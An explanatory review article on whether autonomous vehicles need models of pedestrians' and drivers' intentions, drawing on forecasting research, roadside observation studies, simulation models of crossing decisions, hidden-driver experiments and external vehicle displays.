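# Do autonomous vehicles need models of human intention to drive safely?

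## What would it mean for a car to model a person's intention?

In an autonomous vehicle (AV), software does all the driving, at least within a defined area and set of conditions. Robotaxis are AVs that carry paying passengers, usually with nobody at the wheel. They share city streets with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and their software has to choose a path and speed without knowing what these people will do next. Researchers have long disagreed about how much the software must infer about them, particularly about their intentions. An intention is what a road user is trying to do, such as cross before the car, as distinct from the movement observed so far.

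Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, away from any marked crossing, while a car approaches at 50 km/h from 40 metres away. The car will draw level in just under three seconds. The pedestrian might be about to cross, letting the car go first, or waiting for a friend with no intention of crossing, and all three look much the same from the car.

On one view, human drivers rely on working out what other people think and want, and a machine must do the same. A vision researcher at Harvard argued this in Slate's *The Trollable Self-Driving Car* (2016), after a Google test car ran into a city bus at 2 mph. The researcher wrote that the biggest gap between self-driving cars and people is probably theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others, including beliefs about oneself, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Axios' *Self-driving cars need to be better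 mind readers* (2019) called the lack of human social instincts "arguably the biggest roadblock to autonomy". Quartz's *Self-driving cars still can't mimic the most natural human behavior* added that a driver sees a pedestrian for only a few hundred milliseconds before having to react, and has to fill in the rest from an understanding of people.

In *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* (2024), the psychologist John Wann argues that AVs should have a "theory of road users" that links visible signs such as gaze, gait and age to likely states such as distraction or haste. Wann grants that AVs cope well with motorways and grid-plan cities, but worries about old city centres. Several of the examples are people at kerbs, such as an adult with earbuds in who is staring at a phone and has not looked down the road, or a small child who is not holding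 a parent's hand while the parent is on the phone. An attentive driver gets ready to brake for both.

The opposing view is that the car only needs to estimate where people may go. Its software can do this without inferring what they want. It can forecast movement statistically from recordings of past movement, or it can plan for the worst case by choosing only actions that stay safe whatever others do within stated physical or legal limits.

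### From sensing to control

Driving software traditionally works in a fixed order, which repeats as new sensor data arrive. First, perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a module in Waymo's robotaxis that splits the scene into dozens of such objects, from pedestrians to traffic cones. Our pedestrian becomes an entry with a label, a position and a speed close to zero. Motion forecasting then predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with probabilities. The planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, looks for a route that avoids the forecast positions. Control turns that route into steering, acceleration and braking.

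*VLM-VPI* (2026), which proposes a way to handle pedestrians better, describes both Waymo and the open-source Apollo platform as using this modular sequence. The early stages are better understood than the later ones. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (2020) concluded that the technology for sensing, detecting and tracking pedestrians was mature. Its companion survey, *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020), found that psychological and social models of pedestrians were still an open research question.

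The stages have since begun to merge. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single component, the "World Decoder", that both predicts what other road users will do and generates candidate paths for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks those paths. So there may be no single point at which a finished forecast passes to a planner, which makes it harder to say what the car's software represents about a person.

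### Five grades of model

The simplest model extrapolates current motion. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule that takes the distance and direction a pedestrian moved between the last two observations and repeats that movement at every future step. If a pedestrian is standing still on the kerb, the rule predicts that they will stay there. If a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second, it predicts that they will be almost seven metres further on after 4.8 seconds, well out in the road, although most people stop at the edge to look. The rule cannot express uncertainty about either prediction.

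Constant velocity is nonetheless hard to beat. Schöller and colleagues tested it on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians, observing each for 3.2 seconds and predicting the next 4.8. The rule missed the true position by 0.39 metres on average, while two leading neural networks missed by 0.44 and 0.45. Networks have since caught up. *TrajEvo* (2025), which used a language model to evolve better simple rules, found that its best rule still trailed the most specialised networks on the same recordings. For vehicles, *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) reports a learned model that beat constant velocity at every horizon tested. But *PRISA* (2026), a study of roadside sensors, still found constant velocity competitive at intersections, because most paths there are straight. Schöller's pedestrians were on campuses and in walking zones, and most people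 keep going most of the time. A method can therefore have a low average error in tests like these and still be useless when someone at a kerb decides whether to cross.

A learned forecast of paths can at least express the uncertainty. A network trained on recorded traffic might give our pedestrian a 70 per cent chance of staying put and a 30 per cent chance of stepping out, with a path for each but no reason for either. *VLM-VPI* argues that such forecasts wrongly assume smooth motion, because pedestrians often start or abandon a crossing with no warning in their movement. This is a good objection to forecasts that use only past positions, but it has less force against a network that also receives images of posture and gaze.

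To model a goal, the software needs a hidden variable. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes each road user as having a physical state (position, speed, heading) and an internal state (goals, habits, a picture of the surroundings). Sensors pick up signs of the physical state only, and the software infers the internal one, commonly as a probability for each of a few possible intentions. Suppose it starts with a 30 per cent probability that our pedestrian means to cross, and that people who mean to cross lean forward three times as often as people who don't. If the pedestrian leans forward, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 3 to 7 by three. The odds become 9 to 7, so the probability rises to about 56 per cent while the pedestrian is still on the pavement.

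*DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in words. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, writes several competing interpretations of a scene. It scores each interpretation from 1 to 10 against every new observation and adjusts that interpretation's weight accordingly. "Likely to cross" gains weight when the pedestrian moves towards the lane and loses weight when the pedestrian stays put. The weights express relative support and are not calibrated probabilities.

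Unlike the models described so far, a reaction model makes the forecast depend on what the car does. For example, the pedestrian might have a 90 per cent chance of crossing if the car brakes early, and a 10 per cent chance if it holds its speed. The earlier figure of 30 per cent can be seen as an average of the two, weighted by how often the drivers in the recordings braked. The planner can also use a reaction model to choose an action for its effect on the pedestrian. Camara and colleagues call this active control, and in 2020 they judged it to be at an early stage.

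The most demanding grade represents what the person believes the car will do. Suppose two pedestrians are standing at the same kerb as the car begins to brake. One is watching and concludes that the car will stop, while the other is reading a message and has formed no belief about it. A reaction model fitted to the average pedestrian predicts the same behaviour for both, but a belief model distinguishes them because only the one watching has a reason to step out. The pedestrian may also have a belief about what the car's software predicts the pedestrian will do, and so on without end. Camara and colleagues note that game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, can compute the limit of this regress directly. This requires simplifying assumptions, and the calculation may produce several stable outcomes with no rule for choosing between them.

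Theory of mind in the full sense includes both goals and beliefs, so extrapolation and path forecasts fall outside it. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, excludes trajectory prediction because it cannot explain why a person behaves as they do. Psychologists disagree about whether people infer goals and beliefs by applying something like a theory of how minds work, or by simulation, asking what they would do in the other person's place. Driving software lacks the experience of being a pedestrian that a human driver can use in such a simulation. Cuzzolin expects theory of mind to help most in rare situations, for which recordings are scarce, but leaves open how it could help there if a machine must also learn theory of mind from observation.

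Wann writes that drivers have no access to anyone's actual thoughts, and that a simple set of assumptions about surface behaviour may be enough. Wann therefore places the theory of road users closer to the psychologist James Gibson's account of affordances than to theory of mind. In Gibson's account, behaviour itself carries information about what someone may do next. This approach is roughly a goal model with good cues, or perhaps only a path forecast with them, and is much simpler than modelling beliefs about beliefs.

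Social conventions complicate the ladder because they do not belong to any one person's mind. A social convention is a shared expectation about who does what, which people follow because others do, whether or not it is law. Wann describes one on narrow streets where two queues of cars meet. After a driver has let two or three oncoming vehicles through, it is that driver's turn. Software that had learned this pattern could predict the next driver fairly well without estimating what that driver wants. It would still need to notice a driver who ignores the pattern. Wann also suspects that the conventions vary from place to place.

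### Safety, progress and usefulness

The claim that driving requires mind reading combines three questions, which are whether a car needs a model of human intention to avoid collisions, whether it needs one to make progress in traffic, and whether one would merely be useful. Much of the literature doesn't separate them. Brown and colleagues say that modelling drivers is necessary for "safe and efficient" automated driving, and *VLM-VPI* uses the same pair of words about inferring what pedestrians intend. Yet the harm that *VLM-VPI* describes, a car braking too early for someone who was going to wait, is a problem with progress. So is the one in the *Slate* essay, where a driver on a narrow street realises that nobody will let her through unless she is a little pushy.

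If a car without a given grade of intention model drove enough miles among real pedestrians and hurt no more of them than careful human drivers do, then cars don't need that grade of model to avoid collisions to that standard. A crash would suggest otherwise only if an investigator traced it to the car misreading a person and showed that a slower approach or a better sensor would not have prevented it. Wann says that inferring intent is necessary to avoid congestion, but claims only that it "in some cases may be critical to maintain safety".

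The stronger argument for intention models is that they help a car make progress. With firm braking, a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h, not counting reaction time. A planner that assumed our pedestrian might step out at any moment would have to slow well before drawing level, and do the same for everyone else standing at a kerb. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, the planner can find no acceptable move and the machine stays where it is. The relevant evidence is therefore delay, measured by journey times, blocked junctions and needless stops. It has to come from real traffic or from closed-loop tests, in which the planner's choices change what happens next. An open-loop test compares the planner's output with a recording, in which the pedestrian does the same thing whether the car brakes or not, so it cannot measure how well a model predicts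 reactions to the car. Delaying other drivers can also create danger. Wann points out that an AV can make a legal lane change in front of a faster driver, and that the annoyance this causes can lead to dangerous driving.

Usefulness is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can run the same driver with and without the model. Shi and colleagues tested a driver with and without belief tracking in simulation, on 220 short routes. With belief tracking, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 41 to 54 per cent, and success at giving way rose from 30 to 70 per cent. The benchmark's efficiency score fell from about 135 to 115, so some of the gain may come from more cautious driving. The version without belief tracking still interpreted the scene, but it made a single new guess about intention each time, with no memory of earlier ones. The result therefore supports tracking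 several guesses over time, but it is little evidence about whether a car could manage with no guesses about intention at all.

### Explicit models and implicit information

Camara and colleagues proposed which pedestrian models each level of automation would require. They placed models of interaction, game theory and signalling at Level 4, where the car needs no human attention within its permitted area. Robotaxis work at that level, and Waymo's had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026). Waymo's published account of its software mentions predictions of other road users' behaviour but no separate component for what a pedestrian believes. Perhaps Level 4 requires fewer models than they proposed, or perhaps the networks contain some of this information without anyone having built it in.

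An explicit model is a quantity that engineers name and define in the software, such as the probability that a pedestrian will cross, and can read while the car drives. Implicit information is contained, unlabelled, in a trained network's internal activity. To find it, researchers record that activity and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover some fact from it. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) used probes to recover interpretable features from a motion forecaster with high accuracy. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so researchers also alter the activity and check whether the output changes. When Taş and Wagner did this, the forecasts changed but remained physically feasible. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied the method to driving networks, probing them for the future positions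 of surrounding vehicles. Its interventions suggest that more accurate internal predictions can make plans safer.

A network can learn such information without being trained to. The network in *Auto-JEPA* (2026) learned to represent the car's own future path, with no labels for other road users or their movements. Hiding all the moving road users changed that representation about three times as much as hiding random patches of equal area. Hiding vehicles that mattered to the car's next move had more effect than hiding other vehicles.

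These experiments show that the network makes implicit forecasts and distinguishes relevant vehicles from irrelevant ones, but they don't show that it represents people's beliefs. A test for that would need pairs of pedestrians who move alike, only one of whom has seen the car brake. The network's activity would have to differ between the two, and altering that difference would have to change how the car drives.

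## How do drivers and pedestrians work out who goes first?

The case for giving cars a theory of mind usually rests on the claim that human drivers use one. Some researchers have checked this by watching traffic from the roadside and recording what people do. Others have simulated drivers and pedestrians to find out which mental abilities the simulated people need to behave like real ones.

A driver and a pedestrian can pass each other without interacting, so any count of interactions needs a definition. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) defines a "space-sharing conflict" as a situation in which an observer could reasonably infer that two road users intend to occupy the same piece of road at the same time in the near future. It becomes an interaction when that possibility appears to influence the behaviour of both. If a pedestrian waits for a car and the driver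 goes past without slowing or glancing over, only the pedestrian has adapted, so this is not an interaction. It might be one if the driver had seen the pedestrian and was deliberately looking away to show that the car would not stop.

Whether there is a conflict depends on the observer. If a driver sees someone walking towards the road while looking at a phone, there is a conflict for the driver but not for the pedestrian, who hasn't noticed the car. Markkula and colleagues accept this because real road users, too, must act on what they can see. A conflict may also end without anyone changing course, for example when the driver realises that the person at the kerb is waiting for a bus.

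The same framework defines two kinds of communication. Implicit communication is behavior, such as early braking, that changes a road user's own movement or view of the scene and also gives others information, whether or not it was meant as a message. Looking at someone is implicit because it also lets the person looking see them. Explicit communication, such as a wave, a horn or flashed headlights, only gives others information.

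### What observers recorded

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports observations from six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens where people cross without traffic lights. The main speed limit was 50 km/h. One observer followed a pedestrian from a few metres before the kerb to the far side while another watched the driver. They recorded spoken descriptions of what they saw, then together filled in a checklist of 99 possible events. Of the 989 observations, 701 involved an interaction.

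The observers recorded no horn use, and only two drivers flashed their headlights. They could see the driver's hands in 475 cases and noted a gesture in 19 of them, or 4 per cent. About 6 per cent of pedestrians gestured, while 89 per cent turned to look towards the approaching vehicle.

Drivers and pedestrians negotiated mostly through movement, and the rules of the road explain much of it. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians have priority, 73 per cent of drivers slowed and 55 per cent stopped. At another Munich site, where people crossed outside any marked crossing, none of the 25 drivers slowed, and 24 of the 25 pedestrians slowed or stopped. Pedestrians' behaviour also differed between cities, with 56 per cent slowing or stopping before crossing at the Athens intersection and 85 per cent at the one in Leeds. Local convention or the layout of the two junctions may explain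 the difference.

Lee's team also questioned 144 of the pedestrians just after they had crossed. In Leeds and Athens, people said they relied much more on the vehicle, especially its speed and distance, than on the driver's behaviour, and about half said they had used no information from the driver. In Munich only about a fifth said this, but just 14 people answered there. Overall, 27 per cent reported eye contact with the driver. People could report only what they had noticed themselves doing, so some may have responded to a driver's face without reporting it.

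Lee and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Dey and Terken that reached much the same result. It found that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent" and that eye contact played no major role, but that the way a vehicle stopped was an important cue. Lee and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that pedestrians sometimes don't perceive the driver at all.

These findings apply best to fairly fast roads in moderate traffic. Lee's team avoided rush hour because the observers couldn't keep track of individual encounters, and they expect more gestures at low speeds and in deadlocks. In *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied a busy car park at Leeds railway station, where vehicles generally moved at less than 25 km/h and no formal rule decided who went first. In 66 encounters between a pedestrian and a driver, pedestrians used their hands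 in 17 per cent and drivers in 12 per cent, mostly to say thank you or to indicate right of way. That is about three times the rate at Lee's roadsides, but still a small minority of encounters.

Drivers signalled to each other more often. A third of the 124 encounters between two drivers involved a vehicle signal, usually a turn indicator. Uttley's observers recorded three uses of headlights and one of the horn. The driver the observers had initially picked out went first in 11 of the 25 cases where only that driver signalled, compared with 12 of the 84 where neither did. This is weak evidence that signalling helped drivers go first, because drivers indicate when they are about to manoeuvre anyway.

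### Does eye contact matter?

In the car park, drivers slowed without stopping in 15 of 23 cases when the pedestrian did not look towards them, but in only 12 of 43 when the pedestrian did. When the pedestrian looked, drivers more often either stopped completely or carried on at the same speed. Looking had no detectable effect on who went first. Pedestrians went first in 61 per cent of cases when they hadn't looked and 67 per cent when they had.

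Uttley and colleagues suggest that a look from the pedestrian prompts the driver to make a clear decision, while without one the driver is unsure whether the pedestrian has noticed the car. If that is right, drivers are responding to what they think the pedestrian knows, which is the most demanding kind of model described earlier. But the drivers could simply have learned that people who don't look are more likely to walk into the road. The observers also didn't record exactly where each pedestrian was, and a driver will stop for a pedestrian who is already in front of the car, whether or not the pedestrian is looking.

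Some studies do find that a pedestrian's look or gesture can persuade drivers to give way. Uttley and colleagues cite a field experiment by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015), in which drivers were more likely to give way at a crossing when the pedestrian looked at them. They also cite observations by Crowley-Koch and colleagues (2011) at ten American crossings, where drivers gave way about 12 per cent of the time on average, and up to 45 per cent when the pedestrian raised a hand or held out an arm.

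These results are compatible with Lee's, because a signal can be rare and still work well. Lee's team counted how often people signal of their own accord, while the staring experiment measured what happens when somebody does. The setting probably matters as well. At a marked crossing, the driver already knows what the pedestrian wants, which may not be true in a car park, and a stare may add pressure to obey the rule. The observational studies provide little evidence about mutual eye contact. Lee's team dropped it from the checklist after a pilot because observers at the roadside couldn't be certain it had happened.

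An AV can use a camera to detect where a pedestrian is looking and software to treat that as a cue, but the cue pedestrians get from a driver's gaze is harder to replace. A driver's turned head shows a pedestrian that the driver is looking their way, but as Markkula and colleagues point out, an AV's sensors typically don't visibly turn towards what they are detecting. Designers have proposed external displays to replace this cue.

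Uttley's team found that priority also depended on whether the pedestrian was alone. Drivers went first in 13 of 48 encounters with a lone pedestrian and in none of 18 with a group. An autonomous vehicle's planner could use a pattern like this without estimating any individual's intention.

### Building a simulated driver and pedestrian

Counting gestures doesn't show what goes on in people's heads. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, approached that question by building a mathematical model of a driver and a pedestrian and adding psychological abilities until it behaved like people. They chose five behaviours, all well established in earlier studies, for the model to reproduce:

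- Short-stopping: a driver who is giving way brakes harder than necessary and stops well back, which encourages the pedestrian to cross.
- Priority assertion: a driver who is not giving way speeds up.
- Yield acceptance hesitation: a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is giving way.
- Gap acceptance hesitation: a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is not giving way.
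- Early yield acceptance: a pedestrian sets off before a car that is giving way has come to a stop.

In every version of the model, each person repeatedly considers small changes in speed and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The base version predicts only half a second ahead. Progress raises the value, while being on a collision course, effort, discomfort and breaking a priority rule lower it. This version reproduced yield acceptance hesitation and early yield acceptance without estimating what the other person intends. A simple calculation about the next half-second can therefore produce a pedestrian's step into the road before the car has stopped, even though that step seems to show trust in the driver's intentions.

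The base version failed on the other three behaviours, so Markkula and colleagues added a limited theory of mind. Each simulated person now estimates the probability that the other intends to go first or second. The model can do this by watching the other's movement, by working out which order would be better for the other, or by working out which would be better for the other given what it does itself. It then weights the value of each possible action by those probabilities:

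value of action *a* = P(other goes first, given *a*) × value of *a* if the other goes first + P(other goes second, given *a*) × value of *a* if the other goes second

With this addition, some versions showed gap acceptance hesitation, but none showed short-stopping or priority assertion. The simulated driver looked only half a second ahead, so knowing that the pedestrian has goals was of little use. Over such a short time, the pedestrian's prospects look the same whether the driver brakes a little or a lot, so the simulated driver gains nothing by braking more than it has to.

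The next change let each person add up the expected rewards over the whole encounter, once for going first and once for going second, with later rewards counting for less. Combined with the version of theory of mind that takes the person's own actions into account, this produced short-stopping. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pedestrian has a 50 per cent chance of going if the driver brakes just enough to stop in time, and an 80 per cent chance if the driver brakes harder. The driver values a prompt crossing at 0.6 after gentle braking and at 0.5 after hard braking, which is less comfortable. A stand-off in which both wait is worth only 0.1. Gentle braking is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, and hard braking 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, so the driver brakes hard. This sends the pedestrian a clear signal, although the calculation doesn't reward politeness or communication,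 because the driver gets moving again sooner by sending it.

This version also produced priority assertion, though more weakly than in real drivers. Markkula and colleagues suggest that real drivers may speed up partly to spare the pedestrian a longer wait, and to capture this the model would need to include some concern for the other person. The model had also stopped producing gap acceptance hesitation, which they restored by adding random noise to the simulated eyesight. A pedestrian might judge that a car is four seconds away, give or take a second. If the car is really five seconds away, slowing down delays the pedestrian only slightly, but if it is three seconds away, carrying on could be disastrous. The two errors are the same size, but the second is much more dangerous, so it makes sense to hold back. Adding the noise to the pedestrian's decisions instead only made walking speed vary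 both up and down.

### Testing the model on people

Markkula and colleagues then compared the model with the results of two experiments. In one, 60 people in a virtual-reality room decided whether to cross between two approaching cars, giving 7,200 trials. When the second car was giving way, people tended either to cross early or to wait until it had nearly stopped. The model reproduced this pattern only when it could also combine a series of imprecise observations into a running estimate of the car's position and speed, and let evidence for an action build up over time before committing to it.

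The second experiment put 32 pairs of people, each a driver and a pedestrian, into linked simulators that showed them the same virtual street. The researchers told both to act as they would in real traffic and to imagine that they were late for a meeting. When the car was between three and seven seconds away, a tone that only the pedestrian could hear cued them to step up to the kerb. Half the trials had a zebra crossing. Across 1,280 encounters, who went first depended on how many seconds away the car was and on whether there was a crossing. The model predicted both effects well without being fitted to these data.

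That result is respectable, but it gives limited support to theory of mind in particular. Who went first is a coarse measure, and we would expect both a longer gap and a zebra crossing to favour the pedestrian. Markkula and colleagues ran only their most successful version on the 32 pairs, so we can't tell whether a version without theory of mind would have done worse. They also had to leave out parameter settings in which one of the simulated people got stuck at a standstill. The better evidence for theory of mind is that the simpler versions could not reproduce short-stopping and priority assertion.

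The theory of mind here is also fairly limited. It covers the other person's goals and reactions but not their beliefs, because each simulated person predicts the other from their own view of the scene and keeps no separate record of what the other has seen. It therefore supports the claim that drivers anticipate reactions, but leaves open whether they also track beliefs.

Markkula and colleagues caution that a completely different set of mechanisms might fit the same behaviour as well as such a model does. The brain may instead rely on learned rules of thumb that link what a person sees directly to what they do, perhaps with no internal representation of the other person. They argue that these rules would still have to be very complex to cover all the behaviours.

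Grasso, Lucifora and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Mentalization during Driving* that drivers use theory of mind sparingly because it takes mental effort. An experienced driver can usually follow the rules and react automatically, and only needs to think about other people's intentions when the rules might not hold. They cite a brain-imaging study of London taxi drivers by Spiers and Maguire (2006), which found more activity in regions associated with thinking about other minds. They interpret this as happening when a driver switches from reacting automatically to negotiating with others. If they are right, the average encounter is a poor guide to how much theory of mind matters, because the cases that need it are uncommon.

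### Crossing without a model of the driver

A rival account of crossing leaves out the driver's intentions. In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) treat a pedestrian as someone who makes the best choice available given imperfect eyesight. They tested this on data from 20 people who wore virtual-reality headsets, stood at a zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Some cars kept their speed and others gave way, but all followed a script that did not depend on what the pedestrian did.

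In this experiment, a car that started 32 metres away at 25 km/h and one that started 64 metres away at 50 km/h would both arrive in 4.6 seconds if they kept their speed. When they did, people decided to cross sooner on average with the faster car, a tendency psychologists have often called a bias. When a car was close and giving way, people instead crossed earlier if it was moving slowly, apparently because they took its low speed as a sign that it was going to stop. They also tended to cross earlier when a car that was giving way stopped eight metres short of them rather than four.

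Wang and colleagues' simulated pedestrian learned when to cross by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. It gained 20 points for crossing safely, lost 20 for a collision and received a small penalty for taking time. The fullest version added a penalty for the discomfort of seeing a car grow quickly in its field of view. The pedestrian received imprecise estimates of the car's position and speed, which were worse at greater distances, and nothing that represented the driver's intention. The model still reproduced the effects of speed and of stopping distance. This suggests that the supposed bias may be a reasonable adaptation to poor information, and that a pedestrian can respond to short-stopping without inferring what the driver is thinking.

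This account explains less about why drivers short-stop, because the car was following a script. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) therefore trains a simulated driver and a simulated pedestrian together and compares the results with recordings from a real crossing without signals. In the simplest version, each had perfect information about both parties' position and speed. The version closest to real behaviour limited both what they could see and how they could move. It also did better than a network trained to copy the recordings, though there were few recordings to train on. *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2026), a thesis that brings this work together, reports that the learned encounters included yielding and smooth, human-like changes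 of speed.

Theory of mind may still play a part. Wang's simulated driver practised against a pedestrian that had its own goals and changed its behaviour in response, so it may have learned a good deal about how pedestrians react. That information would be unlabelled, like the information researchers have found inside driving networks. Wang's driver may therefore have absorbed in training the results of the kind of reasoning that Markkula's simulated driver does during the encounter. The difference should appear in unfamiliar situations. A driver that can work out what suits the other person can, in principle, adjust when that person's goals are unusual, whereas one with only learned responses depends on having met something similar before. Wang's simulations, with one pedestrian and one vehicle at a single crossing, don't test this.

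The results so far also don't show which account is closer to human psychology, because the two groups of models were mostly built to explain different behaviours. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which reviews models of crossing, raises the related question of whether pedestrians judge what a car is about to do as a separate step or as part of deciding to cross.

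### What a machine can leave out

Even if people use theory of mind at crossings, it doesn't follow that a machine must. Some of the human abilities in Markkula's model make up for human weaknesses. The simulated pedestrian hesitates because its eyesight is poor, and a car that measures distance with lidar has less reason to. Engineers can also do some of the reasoning in advance. An engineer who knows that people cross sooner when a car stops further back could program it to stop eight metres short of every occupied crossing. The engineer would have used theory of mind, but the car would need only a rule. The rule would be cruder than a good driver's judgement, since the car would stop just as far back for someone who was reading a message and never saw it brake, though the delay would usually be a few seconds.

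Pedestrians will, however, take anything the planner does to the car's speed as a sign of who is going first, even if nobody designed it as one. The pedestrians in Lee's study decided mainly on the basis of vehicles' speed and distance, and pedestrians have no reason to ignore these when the vehicle is an AV. A car that edges forward to see past a parked van may appear to be claiming priority, and one that slows for a junction just beyond the crossing may appear to be giving way.

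Driving more slowly may not always be safer. People in the virtual-reality experiment seemed to take a low speed at close range as a sign that a car would yield. An AV that slowed near a crossing as a precaution, but did not plan to stop, could therefore lead a pedestrian to step out in front of it. It would need to be ready to stop, or to make its plan clear earlier. Misreadings of this general kind do hurt people. Uttley and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis by Habibovic and Davidsson of collisions involving vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, which found that in 70 per cent of cases the person had seen the vehicle but had misunderstood the situation or chosen a bad plan.

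How easily people can read an AV's behaviour also affects forecasts of what they will do. Markkula and colleagues object that most research on predicting road users' movement treats it as something an AV can estimate passively, even though the AV's own behaviour helps determine it. This is a good argument for modelling how people react to the AV, but the model can be purely statistical, provided its training data show responses to different actions by the car.

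A model of human intention can also be useful outside the car. For the last study in the thesis, Wang put a pedestrian derived from Markkula's model into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and had it cross in front of a vehicle running complete AV software. The pedestrian chose gaps more like people do than CARLA's own rule-based pedestrian did, and the vehicle braked more smoothly for it. Wang then searched for the encounters that were most dangerous for the vehicle and used them to tune its braking, which made the simulated crossings safer and quicker.

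## How do people behave when the car has no driver?

If pedestrians decide when to cross mainly by watching a car's speed and distance, an empty driver's seat should make little difference to them. Researchers at Stanford tested this in 2015 by hiding the driver, because California still required a human operator in the driver's seat of every autonomous test car.

For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues dressed the driver as a car seat. The costume was a shell of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover, with see-through black fabric in front of the driver's face. The driver wore black gloves and steered from the bottom of the wheel. They also disguised the car with a lidar and cameras on the roof and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car".

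Most of the encounters took place where the exit from a campus car park crosses a pavement and pedestrians have right of way. A coordinator radioed the driver when to set off, so the car would arrive just as somebody was about to cross. The cameras recorded 67 people, 18 of them at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. Of the 30 people the team interviewed, 26 thought the car was driving itself and 24 saw nobody at the wheel. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided the car by walking round it.

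Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved off again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Others slowed down or stopped for a moment. One said they had waited to see what the car would do and started to cross, then stopped again because it seemed about to go. A human driver who stopped and then lurched forward would probably have had the same effect, but the experiment can't confirm this because the team never drove the same car with a visible driver. The team also relied on their own judgement of the paths people took to conclude that people crossed normally.

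Later experiments had similar results. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2019) reports that everyone in its field study crossed in front of the car, some without noticing anything unusual about it. For *On face value* (2025), Large, Harvey and colleagues filmed 520 pedestrians at four crossing points on a Nottingham campus. Only four crossed behind the car, and more than 80 per cent kept walking at the same speed. A few stopped to take a photograph, and some gestured, apparently to thank the driver they couldn't see.

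One explanation is that many people don't look at the driver's seat. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* reviews 15 recent articles, including a Dutch hidden-driver study in which 30 per cent of cyclists noticed without prompting that the driver was missing, and 98 per cent noticed when prompted. Experiments tend to find that people treat an automated vehicle differently when they are told it is automated, but often find no difference when they aren't told.

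People's behaviour changes in some small ways. In a German study in the same special issue, pedestrians and cyclists started crossing sooner in front of an apparently driverless car that was turning, and looked at it more often, though fewer than one in five correctly identified it as automated. Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, observed 130 people in the Netherlands and found that groups looked at an apparently driverless car for longer than lone pedestrians did, but the reverse was true for an ordinary car.

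People may also feel less comfortable without behaving differently. *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a virtual-reality experiment with an approaching car whose driver was attentive, distracted or absent. These differences had no effect on how people crossed, but people gave the attentive driver better ratings in questionnaires about risk and control.

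### Should the car announce what it will do?

Designers have proposed external displays, often called external human-machine interfaces or eHMIs, that use lights, symbols, text or a cartoon face to show people outside the car what it is doing or about to do. Vice reported that Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested light signals with a hidden driver over about 1,800 miles.

Merat and colleagues cite a survey of 664 people in Greece, France and Switzerland who had encountered slow automated vehicles in shared spaces. Respondents gave the highest rating to a message acknowledging that the vehicle had detected them.

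Pedestrians make less use of a display than of the car's speed and distance. Large's team fitted their car with three designs. One showed a pair of eyes and a smile with the words "I'm giving way", another showed a car symbol with a similar message, and the third was only a moving light. Of 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 had noticed the display before they decided, and ten said it had influenced them. When respondents named the most important piece of information, 40 per cent of answers were the car's speed, 29 per cent its distance and 16 per cent the display. This agrees with what pedestrians in Leeds and Athens told Lee's team about ordinary cars. Of the 18 respondents who rated the moving light, 15 found it unclear.

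However, the Nottingham study was an easy test of the displays because the car gave way to everybody. Their message was therefore always true, and the car's braking soon confirmed it.

Virtual-reality experiments provide stronger support for displays, since people in them often start crossing sooner. But crossing sooner is also the main danger. Lee and Domeyer describe an experiment by Lau and colleagues (2024) in which a display that signalled yielding produced the earliest crossings and the highest trust. When the researchers paired that display with a car that did not yield, three of 31 people crossed unsafely. Nobody did so when the car had no display, or one that showed only that it was automated. Three people is a small number, but the mechanism is plausible, because people save time with a display by stepping out before the car's movement has shown that it is stopping. This leaves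 them more exposed if the message is wrong.

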